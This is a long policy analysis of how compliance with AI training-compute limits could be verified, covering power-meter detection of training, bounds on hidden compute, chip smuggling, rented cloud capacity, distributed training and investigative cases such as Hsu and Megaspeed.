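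For nearly all of the 13 per cent of runs that went undetected through the first day, the evidence did not grow on average, so running this test for longer would not have caught them. Even so, a one-in-eight chance of staying hidden does not seem worth almost double the cost.

The amount of extra compute needed to avoid detection is uncertain, though. Kimpson and colleagues measured it on a model with 30 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. When they tuned the training settings for the harder-to-detect form, the extra compute it needed fell from 93 to 81 per cent. A state with good engineers might reduce it further.

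### Permitted work that looks like training

The tracker detects a steady rhythm, which work other than training can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model, including a scientific program with a regular cycle, inference requests sent on a timer, and the chip's own power-management system. They tested these with more elaborate classifiers, and every classifier flagged each load as training at least 97 per cent of the time. Bulk inference jobs, such as running a model through a large set of test questions, might also have a steady rhythm.

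For each site, a verifier could keep a list of periodic signals known to come from sources other than training, as gravitational-wave researchers do for noise in their instruments. Compiling the list would require access to the hardware, and the verifier would have to assume that training could go unnoticed at the listed frequencies.

Permitted training is a harder problem because a compute threshold allows all training below it, and the tracker would detect those runs too. It cannot identify which job a rhythm belongs to or how large the job is, so it might raise alarms constantly at a busy research site. The method is better suited to a site that has declared only inference.

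Data centres may also smooth their power use with batteries or similar equipment, because large synchronised swings can disturb the electricity grid. Enough smoothing would remove the rhythm before it reached the meter. The verifier could place a second meter between that equipment and the chips, although this becomes more intrusive if the equipment is inside the server racks. The simulations also cover only training in which all the chips stay synchronised.

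### Comparing work with its declaration

A monitor can learn what the declared work looks like and flag everything else, instead of learning what forbidden work looks like. To hide training, an operator would then have to make it resemble one particular workload, which is harder than making it look unlike training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this approach with a coil on the power cable of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity using a model with 168 million parameters.

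The monitor learned only from recordings of three declared activities: reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. It uses an isolation forest, which divides the recordings with random cuts. An unusual window ends up on its own after only a few cuts, so it gets a high score. The monitor raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows score above a threshold.

The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise that it had been given no examples of. Kimpson also hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, inside recordings of declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds.

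The detector raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It raised no false alarms during the roughly 28 minutes when the chip was generating answers. That is too short a period to establish a low rate, and Kimpson calculates that the true rate could be as high as 6.3 false alarms an hour, or about 150 a day for each chip.

He compared his monitor with classifiers trained on examples of forbidden work, including two that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. He tested those two on his own recordings. One caught all three runs in which training and inference shared the chip, but it also labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4 per cent of those windows but completely missed one of the three runs. High accuracy on one set of recordings evidently does not guarantee good results on another, even from the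 same type of chip.

The new approach depends heavily on the recordings of declared work. If they leave something out, the monitor usually fails obviously. When Kimpson gave it no recordings of an idle chip, the monitor raised alarms for 99.97 per cent of idle time. Silent failures are more dangerous. If the recordings contain some training, the monitor can learn to accept it and then miss hidden training without raising alarms on declared work. An honest mistake can have the same effect. In one test, Kimpson omitted idle time from the recordings that define normal work but included it in those used to set the threshold. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work.

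Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings and make sure that no training took place. They would also need several sessions, because a short reference from one day flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. Running known training now and then would also test whether the monitor flags it. This test exposed the faulty monitor in the example, which flagged only 0.17 per cent of known training, while a working one flagged all of it. But a monitor that recognises ordinary training can still miss a well-disguised run, so the test has to include disguised runs too.

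An alarm from this monitor shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which may not be a forbidden training run. The monitor was correctly in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time during undeclared non-AI work. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which obliges inspectors to investigate but does not establish a violation.

The operator also has to declare every kind of work in advance. That seems manageable for a data centre that serves a few models to customers. But researchers at an AI company try new programs all the time, so a site used for research might need new recordings every day.

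### How much work a power reading can rule out

Detecting training is only part of the problem, because a compute limit applies to the number of operations. Every operation uses energy, so it is natural to ask whether an electricity reading could reveal how many operations took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the equation

P = rF + P₀

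P is the power draw, F is the number of operations per second, and r is the energy each operation takes. P₀ is the overhead, the power the chip would use if it did no calculations.

The difficulty is that r varies. If 150 watts go into calculation and each operation takes 1 picojoule (a trillionth of a joule), the chip performs 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 2 picojoules, it performs half as many for the same meter reading. In measurements on A100s, the energy per operation ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules. Most of that spread came from the number format, since operations on longer numbers take more energy. Changing only the values in the calculation changed the energy by a factor of nearly two, because the values determine how many transistors switch.

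Kimpson and colleagues calculated the largest amount of hidden work that a power reading cannot exclude, as a fraction of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format. They assume an accurate meter and declared work that really took place. The bound is

β = min[h(r_hi − r_lo)/r_cov + ΔP₀/(r_cov × F_max), (1 − h)γ]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for an A100 |
|---|---|---|
| h | Share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses | 0.42 (the worst case) |
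| r_hi, r_lo | Highest and lowest energy per declared operation | 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules |
| r_cov | Lowest energy per hidden operation | 0.51 picojoules |
| ΔP₀ | Uncertainty about the overhead | 41.2 watts |
| F_max | Peak speed in the declared 16-bit format | 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second |
| γ | Peak speed in the hidden 8-bit format, relative to F_max | 2 |

The first expression in the brackets is the energy limit. The verifier cannot tell how much energy the declared work and the overhead needed, so some energy could have gone into hidden work without making the total look suspicious. The second expression is the chip time left over after the declared work. With the values in the table, both equal 1.16, so the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's entire declared capacity. The figure can exceed one because the hidden work may use a format that runs twice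 as fast.

This is a worst case that perhaps no real program could reach. When Kimpson and colleagues compared honest and dishonest runs with the same total energy, the dishonest ones hid work equal to as much as 0.41 of capacity. The true maximum for this setup is between 0.41 and 1.16, so a power meter alone is a poor measure of compute.

More information narrows the bound, with each row of the table below adding to the one before.

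| What the verifier knows or assumes | Largest amount of hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work needs, from rerunning it | 0.34 |
| That hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two measured AI workloads | 0.071 |
| That the overhead is that of a chip in use, not a cold one | 0.059 |

The second row also requires the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, because it affects the voltage and hence the energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of checking clock speed is currently deployable, and that without one the bound stays at about 1. The third row assumes something about work that the verifier cannot see. A verifier might therefore achieve the 0.059 figure under favourable conditions, but nobody can achieve it today.

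Even a bound of 0.059 could leave a large training run undetected at a large site. At peak throughput, 100,000 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations in 180 days, and 0.059 of that is about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nine times the European threshold. This is only an illustration, because the researchers measured the bound on A100s, one at a time, and have not extended it to other chips or a whole data centre. If it did carry over, the verifier would have to lower it to about 0.006 to exclude a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP at that site. At a site with 10,000 H100s, 0.059 would be just low enough to exclude a run of that size.

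These figures also weaken Rahman and Tajdari's argument for energy as a signal. They correctly point out that training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, and conclude that an operator cannot make the two use the same amount of energy. But a verifier who sees only the energy doesn't know how many tokens the chip processed or how much energy each operation took.

### Recognising training and measuring it

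Power measurements can catch at least 96 per cent of simulated training runs yet fail to exclude hidden work larger than the chip's declared capacity, because the two tasks use different information. The tracker relies on timing, and power still rises and falls about once a second even if a training step takes half as much energy as expected. The bound on hidden work uses only the total energy over the whole period, so it ignores this rhythm and is subject to all the uncertainty about energy per operation.

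Each method also covers work that the other can miss. The tracker can detect a training run too small to stand out in the total, but it can't reliably measure the run's size. If it detects a rhythm for 29 days, the verifier knows roughly how long the training lasted but still needs other evidence of how many chips took part. The energy total includes work with no steady rhythm, such as generating text to train another model, but the bound is too loose to show whether a moderate amount of it happened.

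The choice of method therefore depends on the rule. If an agreement bans training at certain sites, a persistent rhythm would be enough to justify an inspection, and the size of the run would matter less. If it allows training up to 10²⁵ FLOP, the verifier would need to identify the separate runs and measure each one. The most useful improvement in the power bound, from 1.16 to 0.34, comes from rerunning declared work, which requires the same access to programs and data as checking a training transcript.

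## Training the monitoring does not cover

Signed reports, training transcripts and power readings cover only the chips that the verifier monitors. Even if all this evidence is accurate, a large run can escape notice if it uses other chips or is split among several providers that each see only part of it. As training methods improve, a developer may also produce a powerful model with a run too small for the rules to cover.

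### Chips outside the system

Researchers usually count unmonitored chips in H100-equivalents, which measure a chip's speed relative to an Nvidia H100. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents between 2022 and the end of 2025, counting chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. If 1 per cent of that stock were outside the monitoring system and used for a single training run at 40 per cent utilisation, it could complete 10²⁵ FLOP in a day and a half.

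Nvidia chips older than the H100 lack its attestation features. The most important is the A100, launched in 2020, which has about a third of the H100's speed. Nvidia's data-centre division took in roughly $32 billion in the three financial years to January 2023. If half of that paid for A100s at about $10,000 each, Nvidia sold 1.6 million of them, which together are about as fast as 500,000 H100s. This estimate could be wrong by a factor of two either way, and it ignores later sales and scrapped chips.

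Smuggled chips have received much closer study. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the number that reached China in two ways. The first takes the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents described in indictments and press investigations into missing chips, and scales that figure up to account for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each handles. The two medians, about 530,000 and 700,000, are close enough to be reassuring, although some of the same chips may appear in both sets of evidence. The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts between 10 and 80 per cent. Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server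 exports to China.

The computing power of chips from makers outside the system is hard to estimate, even when shipments are known. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 28 per cent of the market, according to figures from the research firm IDC in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). Four other Chinese makers together had 19 per cent. But these chips are slower than Nvidia's best. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that Huawei would produce about 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 if it made 2 million chips, a deliberately generous assumption. IDC's figures imply little more than half that many chips, which would lower the share to about 2 per cent. The Hudson Institute cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's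 B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. A B300 does roughly the work of two and a half H100s.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Share needed for a 29-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| A100s | About 500,000 (250,000–1 million) | 2% (1–4%) |
| Smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | 1.5% (0.6–3.4%) |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 155,000–400,000 | 2.5–6.5% |
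| Exempt and military sites | Unknown | Unknown |

The last column is low in every row, but a country with enough chips may not have them in one place. Many of the smuggled chips went to buyers who ordered a few hundred at a time. An organiser would have to bring 10,000 of them together, with fast links and a power supply.

Governments do not publish how many AI chips their armed forces and intelligence agencies run, so outsiders cannot estimate a credible range for the last row. A treaty that exempts military sites entirely would leave a gap as large as the sites' owners chose to make it. Inspectors could limit the gap by counting the chips that enter an exempt site, without seeing what the chips are used for. At 40 per cent utilisation, a site with 800 H100s would take a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

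### Renting chips abroad

A location check does not show who is using a chip, and China's AI companies rent many chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026. Among clusters large enough for advanced training, the share was a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The Institute for Progress estimated 1 million for 2026 and expected 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* reports that about three-quarters of this capacity is in South-East Asia. These estimates are uncertain. In April, ChinaTalk had put the rented share at more than a third of China's compute, but it revised the figure after building a new model.

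Customer-identity checks, often called know-your-customer checks after similar rules for banks, are the obvious response. As Ansari describes them, a cloud provider establishes who the customer is, who ultimately owns it, who runs it and what it wants the chips for. The provider can also track each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at, say, half of a legal threshold. This requires only billing records, not access to the customer's code or data.

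American export rules increasingly require such checks. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences to sell some advanced chips to China, and its Bureau of Industry and Security requires applicants to list any remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The department's November 2026 rule on remote access goes much further. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule treats switching chips to a prohibited use as a transfer, so a data centre's owner can need a licence even if it did not help import them. Operators already renting to companies from China and the other restricted countries have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

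Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. The National Law Review reports that for those exempt sales, the supplier must tell the government each month who is involved, where the chips are going, which product they are and how many it sold. This reporting requirement would be useful for a chip register.

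The rule has large exceptions. According to ChinaTalk, it does not currently cover data centres inside the United States. It also exempts chips used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products to show a user. That exemption could matter a great deal in the Malaysian state of Johor, where the company that runs the two largest sites gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one customer with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. A government would have to check that the chips run only recommender systems, and power and telemetry studies have only begun to address this kind of workload classification.

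The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export regulations. The Standard reports that the proposed Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over such services, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. A data-centre company that loses business under the rule would have grounds to challenge it in court.

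Using a model, ChinaTalk estimates that for every 10 percentage points of rented compute the rule actually stops, the growth of China's frontier compute will be delayed by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Nobody knows how much the rule will stop, since that depends on how many licences BIS grants and how much capacity reaches Chinese companies through intermediaries.

Even with perfect enforcement, a verifier would know who rents the chips but not what they train. A licensed customer could use its whole allocation for one model or for a thousand small jobs. Identity checks therefore help most alongside a record of how much computing power each customer uses.

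### One run, several providers

Usage records also have a gap, because each provider records only the computing it supplies. Suppose a company rents 2,500 H100s from each of four providers for 29 days to train one model. Each provider records 72,500 chip-days, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a quarter of the European threshold, while the whole run uses about 10²⁵ FLOP. Although all four records are accurate, none indicates a large run.

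Monitoring could miss a considerable amount of training, since *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold are available to rent. Ansari considers billing records the most readily available evidence but notes that they do not total use across providers or cover chips that a company owns.

Pooled reporting would give a correct total. Each provider would report every large customer's chip-days and ultimate owner to a central body, which would add up the chip-days for each owner, including those from the customer's own chips. In the example, the body would see 290,000 chip-days under one name. It could then ask for training transcripts or a workload certificate.

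A pooled total is only an upper limit on the size of a run. A company that serves customers from four data centres, for speed or in case one fails, would produce the same total as the company in the example. The central body would need evidence of which chips worked together, and no deployed method supplies it. It would also have to recognise when several company names belong to one customer. Providers would probably object to handing over their customer lists. A body that covered only one country would also miss capacity rented in another.

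The November rule partly applies this idea. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule adds up the computing power that a company from a restricted country can use across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work "as a unified whole". Two sites training one model would presumably count as linked. But if they have different owners, each owner may be unaware of the other's site, and the rule creates no central body to tell them.

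### Training across distant sites

Splitting a training run across sites is harder than splitting the bill for it, because the chips have to exchange weight updates. For the 100-billion-parameter model, a full set of updates is 200 gigabytes. If a training step takes ten seconds, the sites have to exchange at least 20 gigabytes a second.

Companies with fast private networks can already train a model across several data centres. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, this way. Such a run still needs big sites and high-capacity links between them, so it has a large physical footprint.

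Low-communication training moves much less data between sites. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it alone for hundreds of steps. The sites then combine their accumulated changes and start again from the result. Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a well-known version, DiLoCo, in 2023. With eight groups of chips, it matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less, but the largest model they tested had only 400 million parameters.

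Later projects were much bigger. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens using chips on three continents. In early 2026 came Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. By the 6ND rule, its training took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1, but about a twentieth of the European threshold and a thousandth of a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

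Frontier-sized runs have used several sites with fast links, and much smaller runs have used slow ones, but no public run appears to have combined frontier size with slow links. The gap is mainly one of scale, and a state with good engineers might manage such a run. It would probably face some penalty, because copies of the model that train apart for longer drift further from one another, and every site needs enough chips to hold the whole model.

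*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a verifier facing a well-resourced state may have to monitor even fairly small data centres, because several sites of, say, 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run. This would make a treaty much harder to run than one that could ignore small sites. The paper also favours putting more effort into tracking chips than into looking for secret buildings, partly because many data centres can now act as one.

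### Limiting the links between groups of chips

Scher and Thiergart discuss a physical remedy, capping the amount of data that can enter or leave a small group of chips. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link would carry the text that goes in and out during inference, but not the corrections that chips have to exchange during training. The verifier would need physical access to install and watch the equipment, but would not need to see any code.

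The method works because text is much less data to send than weights. If 128 H100s together generate 100,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, they need to send out 0.4 megabytes a second. Ordinary training of the 100-billion-parameter model would need 50,000 times as much. A group of 128 H100s cut off from other groups would take more than six years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

Low-communication training narrows the margin. If the groups exchange corrections every 500 steps, the 100-billion-parameter model needs about 40 megabytes a second, or 100 times the cap. Distributed training projects also compress what they send, which could remove much of the remaining margin. A verifier might therefore have to set the cap so low that it interferes with honest work. A service that handles video or long documents needs far more capacity than one that handles short messages. Installing an updated model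 would take nearly six days over the capped link, so the operator would want exceptions, and inspectors would have to supervise each one.

Any cap that permits inference would also permit some forbidden work. The groups could generate text for training another model elsewhere and send it out through the link, as they do with answers to customers. A cap also makes no sense at a research site, whose purpose is to train models. It seems most promising as a backup to power monitoring at a data centre that has declared only inference. Scher and Thiergart expect most such methods to be hard to secure against a determined state.

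### What a fixed threshold means after two years

A compute threshold becomes a worse guide to a model's ability over time, even if monitoring covers every chip in the world. Developers keep finding better model designs, data and training methods, so reaching a given level of ability takes less compute each year. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that this algorithmic efficiency improves about 6x a year, with a range from 1x to 50x. Its earlier work on language models had suggested about 3x.

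If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, the compute needed after t years for an ability that takes C₀ today is

C = C₀ / gᵗ

The table starts from an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to reach now and shows the position two years later.

| Yearly gain | Compute needed | Chip-days on H100s | H100s needed to finish in 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x (no progress) | 10²⁵ FLOP | 290,000 | 10,000 |
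| 3x | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 32,000 | 1,100 |
| 6x | 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 8,000 | 280 |
| 50x | 4 × 10²¹ FLOP | 120 | 4 |

At 3x, a developer could reach the same ability with a ninth of the compute, well below the threshold. At 6x, it would need a thirty-sixth of the compute and 280 chips, which is below even the November rule's limit of about 750. A run kept just under 10²⁵ FLOP would match a model that takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today if the rate is 3x, or 3.6 × 10²⁶ if it is 6x.

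The range is so wide that the middle rows are better read as scenarios than forecasts. Researchers cannot observe efficiency directly, so they infer it by comparing models that differ in many ways. Some improvements may help only large runs, in which case small developers would gain less than the table suggests.

Thresholds can also become too broad. Ansari notes that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a threshold set to cover a few leading models soon covers many ordinary ones. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold, but the AI Act has no formula for adjusting it automatically. Regulators have to raise a threshold to keep the number of regulated models manageable but lower it to track a fixed level of danger, so a single threshold cannot do both.

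### Ability that the training total misses

The 6ND rule was a good guide to ability when pretraining, the long first stage of learning from text, took nearly all the compute. Reinforcement learning after pretraining has made it a weaker guide. Two models with the same total compute may now differ greatly in ability because their developers divided it differently between the stages. Much of the later stage is inference, so small groups of chips can do it separately, and from outside it may look like serving customers.

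Distillation lets a developer acquire capabilities that another developer paid to train. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's best models are about six and a half months behind the American ones, although the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress names distillation as one of the main reasons the gap is so small. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had disrupted unauthorised distillation, which it attributed to several Chinese developers, including Moonshot. Moonshot denies that the improvements in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and credits design changes instead. Whichever account is right, the number of chips a country has predicts the quality of its models less well than one might expect.

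A finished model can also give better answers by using more compute on each one, usually by writing out a long chain of reasoning before answering. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and one with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 2 × 10¹⁶. The weights and the total training compute are the same in both cases. A million of the longer answers a day would keep about 580 H100s busy, which is affordable for a company or a state. A training threshold does not limit this use, so the same permitted model can be much more capable when its operator has many chips.

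### Whether frontier runs still need large clusters

Defenders of compute tracking reply that efficiency gains help large developers as well as small ones. A developer with 100,000 chips can apply the same improvements as one with 1,000 and will stay ahead, so the most capable model at any moment should still come from a large and visible cluster.

Recent events in China support this. Lin reports that Zhipu's next flagship model, due in November 2026, was behind schedule, and that a source thought the new American restrictions could delay it further. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all its overseas compute could lengthen the gap between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that limits on remote access would mostly affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship releases, whereas stopping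 distillation would affect smaller updates sooner. Losing big clusters would hardly matter if small or scattered ones could replace them. Big clusters are also easy to find. By ChinaTalk's count, three data centres in Johor hold about 94 per cent of the capacity that Epoch AI has recorded at foreign sites with probable Chinese customers.

But these companies had little reason to hide their clusters. Scher and Thiergart expect large runs to take place in a few large data centres as long as nobody restricts them. Once an agreement restricts these runs, they expect violations to be covert and widely distributed. Today's visible clusters are therefore weak evidence of how a state would behave under a treaty.

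The reply also concerns whoever is in the lead, whereas a treaty may concern a fixed level of ability. Watching the largest clusters is a sensible plan if the danger lies in someone being first to a new capability, but it works only for a limited time if the danger lies in anyone having that capability. If the hardware needed falls sixfold a year, work that needs 10,000 H100s now will need about 280 in two years, too few to notice from satellite images or electricity use. Tracking could still give time to prepare, which may be very valuable, but the verifier should expect the protection to wear off.

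### Which gaps wider coverage could close

| Gap | Would wider coverage close it? |
|---|---|
| Older chips | Largely: inspectors can count them until they become too slow to matter |
| Smuggled chips | Partly: stricter controls on new sales would leave the existing stock |
| Makers outside the system | Yes, if their governments join |
| Exempt and military sites | Only if states accept at least a count of chips |
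| Rented compute | Largely, with identity checks in every country that hosts large data centres |
| Runs divided among known providers | Largely, with pooled totals and proof of which chips worked together |
| More efficient training | No |
| Distillation and compute spent on answers | No, unless the rules count something other than one model's training |

The problems in the upper rows are mostly political. Identity checks and shared records need no scientific advance, although proving which chips worked together still does. The checks and records are hard to put in place because every important country has to take part, and a country that stays out can attract the customers others turn away.

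A verifier can respond to more efficient training only by lowering the compute threshold, which quickly increases the number of inspectors needed. Shavit's estimate of 232 inspectors for a worldwide system assumed a threshold of about 10²⁵ FLOP, and the number is inversely proportional to the threshold. If training efficiency improved 3x a year, the system would need about 2,100 inspectors after two years, or about 8,400 at 6x a year, even if nobody built another chip. Governments might prefer to regulate finished models based on tests for dangerous abilities, and use compute mainly to decide which developers to examine first.

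## Combining technical evidence with investigation and intelligence

A chip outside the monitoring system sends no data to the verifier, but people still have to sell it, ship it, install it and pay for its electricity. They leave records, and some may talk to investigators. Investigators have already found smuggled AI chips this way, although none of the cases below involved a secret training run.

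Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence as full "layers" of verification, because each could in principle reveal any kind of violation. They treat financial audits, satellite images and searches for hidden sites as supplements, because an operator could evade each one.

### Sales and customs records

Trade records help most with chips that nobody has declared. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit networks, searched Chinese government records, South-East Asian trade data and company registers. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Six months of procurement records showed that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 more.

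C4ADS says these figures almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips identified by name in documents. At $30,000 each, $13.4 million would buy about 450 chips, less than a thousandth of the estimated number smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Public records can therefore show that a smuggling route exists, but they don't reliably show how many chips pass through it.

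Investigators with legal powers can compare several documents about the same goods. The Los Angeles Times article *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes a federal indictment that cites a purchase order for 27 H100 servers, a packing list showing their shipment to Kuala Lumpur, and an email in which an alleged accomplice told a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to China. The email matters most because the purchase order and packing list are consistent with a lawful sale. No court has yet tested these allegations.

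Baker and colleagues suggest similar checks on a company's accounts. An auditor could ask whether its cash flows add up, or whether its declared work makes sense for its business. For example, an auditor would have reason to question an AI company that claimed to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulation. Forged documents can defeat an audit, but the company usually needs an accomplice for each forgery.

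### A case that ended in guilty pleas

In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* says that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s in eight months. The Wire China, citing Hsu's plea agreement, reports a plan to buy over 7,000 chips. That many chips could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about six weeks at 40 per cent utilisation, but they were meant for more than one buyer and some never arrived.

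Hsu bought the chips from Lenovo. He told the company that the first batch was for a customer in the United States, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen, and the chips travelled through New York and Singapore to Hong Kong. He said the second batch, of 300 circuit boards with eight GPUs each, was for a company in Thailand. Commerce Department agents detained part of that order in Atlanta in February 2025.

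In early May, agents received a tip about pallets of Nvidia GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse. Two days later they sent an undercover agent there, and soon afterwards removed the chips. According to court documents, people connected with the buyer thought thieves had taken them and paid a $1 million ransom into an account the government controlled.

The key evidence was bank transfers, including more than $50 million from China, and the false statements to Lenovo. Prosecutors also cite a group chat in which another man allegedly told warehouse workers to cover Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. He and a third defendant have pleaded not guilty.

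Attestation would have been useless while the chips sat in boxes, but a register that required each chip to reply every month might have limited the damage. The first batch left the country in November 2024, and Hsu paid the deposit on the second in mid-January. By then Lenovo could have known that no chip from the first batch had ever sent a reply from the United States, and refused the new order. The register would not have shown what Hsu knew or who paid him. Prosecutors had to establish that from messages and bank records.

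### What inspectors see

Inspectors can already confirm that chips exist by visiting a site. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for unfinished technology. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to show whether any leave. Baker and colleagues add a practice from nuclear inspection, which is to check a building's design during construction so that nobody can later hide equipment in an undeclared room.

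Inspectors can still be fooled. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports that a Taiwanese broker admitted conspiring to violate export controls and obstructing justice, among other counts. According to the indictment, he and another broker filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working "dummy" servers before a Commerce Department inspection, and used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto them. The case against two other defendants is still open.

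Attestation would have helped a great deal here, because a dummy server has no chip to sign a reply. The inspector could have chosen a few servers at random, switched them on and sent each GPU a nonce. Even if a tenth of the servers had been genuine, testing two would have exposed at least one dummy 99 per cent of the time. The test would require a power supply and some time, and it would be reliable only if nobody had extracted the genuine chips' keys.

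A visit also shows only what is on site that day. Tom's Hardware reports that some smugglers have removed the accelerators from servers after an inspection. A second challenge a month later could reveal the removal without another visit.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips in South-East Asia to Chinese customers, including Alibaba. These rentals were generally legal until the American rule on remote access in November 2026. Investigators are trying to establish whether Megaspeed also moved chips into China without a licence.

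The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 after detecting suspicious activity through its own monitoring, according to the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Officials had noticed that Megaspeed was importing more chips than its disclosed data centres could hold, according to Tom's Hardware.

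Hindustan Times' *Cases against Megaspeed, the Singapore firm tied to Jensen Huang's brief ouster* sets out the published evidence. Bloomberg used customs records to count at least 136,000 GPUs imported between 2023 and November 2025, more than half of them Blackwells. Nvidia staff who visited the data centres in 2025 found only a few thousand Blackwells. If 65,000 chips were missing, they could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about four and a half days, even at the speed of H100s.

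The gap is a good reason to investigate but does not prove diversion. The staff visits and the customs count covered different periods, so some chips may have arrived after a visit. Nvidia says its staff saw earlier imports in Megaspeed's warehouses, though it would not say whether the numbers matched. Two data-centre companies disputed Nvidia's account of which servers were at their sites.

| Claim | What supports it |
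|---|---|
| Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs | Bloomberg's count from customs records |
| The chips missing from data centres were in warehouses | Nvidia's statement |
| Some servers went to a Shanghai company in breach of export rules | A Wall Street Journal report; Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
| Most of the hardware went to China through Indonesia | One unnamed Indonesian official |
| Megaspeed broke American export law | No public finding |

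The Indonesian claim comes from a source in The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026), who said that police acting on an FBI request had found racks, apparently never unpacked, and no GPUs. NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026) reports that shipping records show the Indonesian subsidiary importing H100s and other Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026. The records are evidence that chips arrived in Indonesia, but not that they left for China.

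Singapore's separate inquiry has been just as inconclusive so far. According to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026), it began in February 2025 and concerned possible false declarations in server purchases. Singaporean prosecutors have charged several people with fraud in a case about Nvidia servers. *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (ETV Bharat, 2026) relays a report that one of them helped run Megaspeed, but prosecutors did not name the company in the charges.

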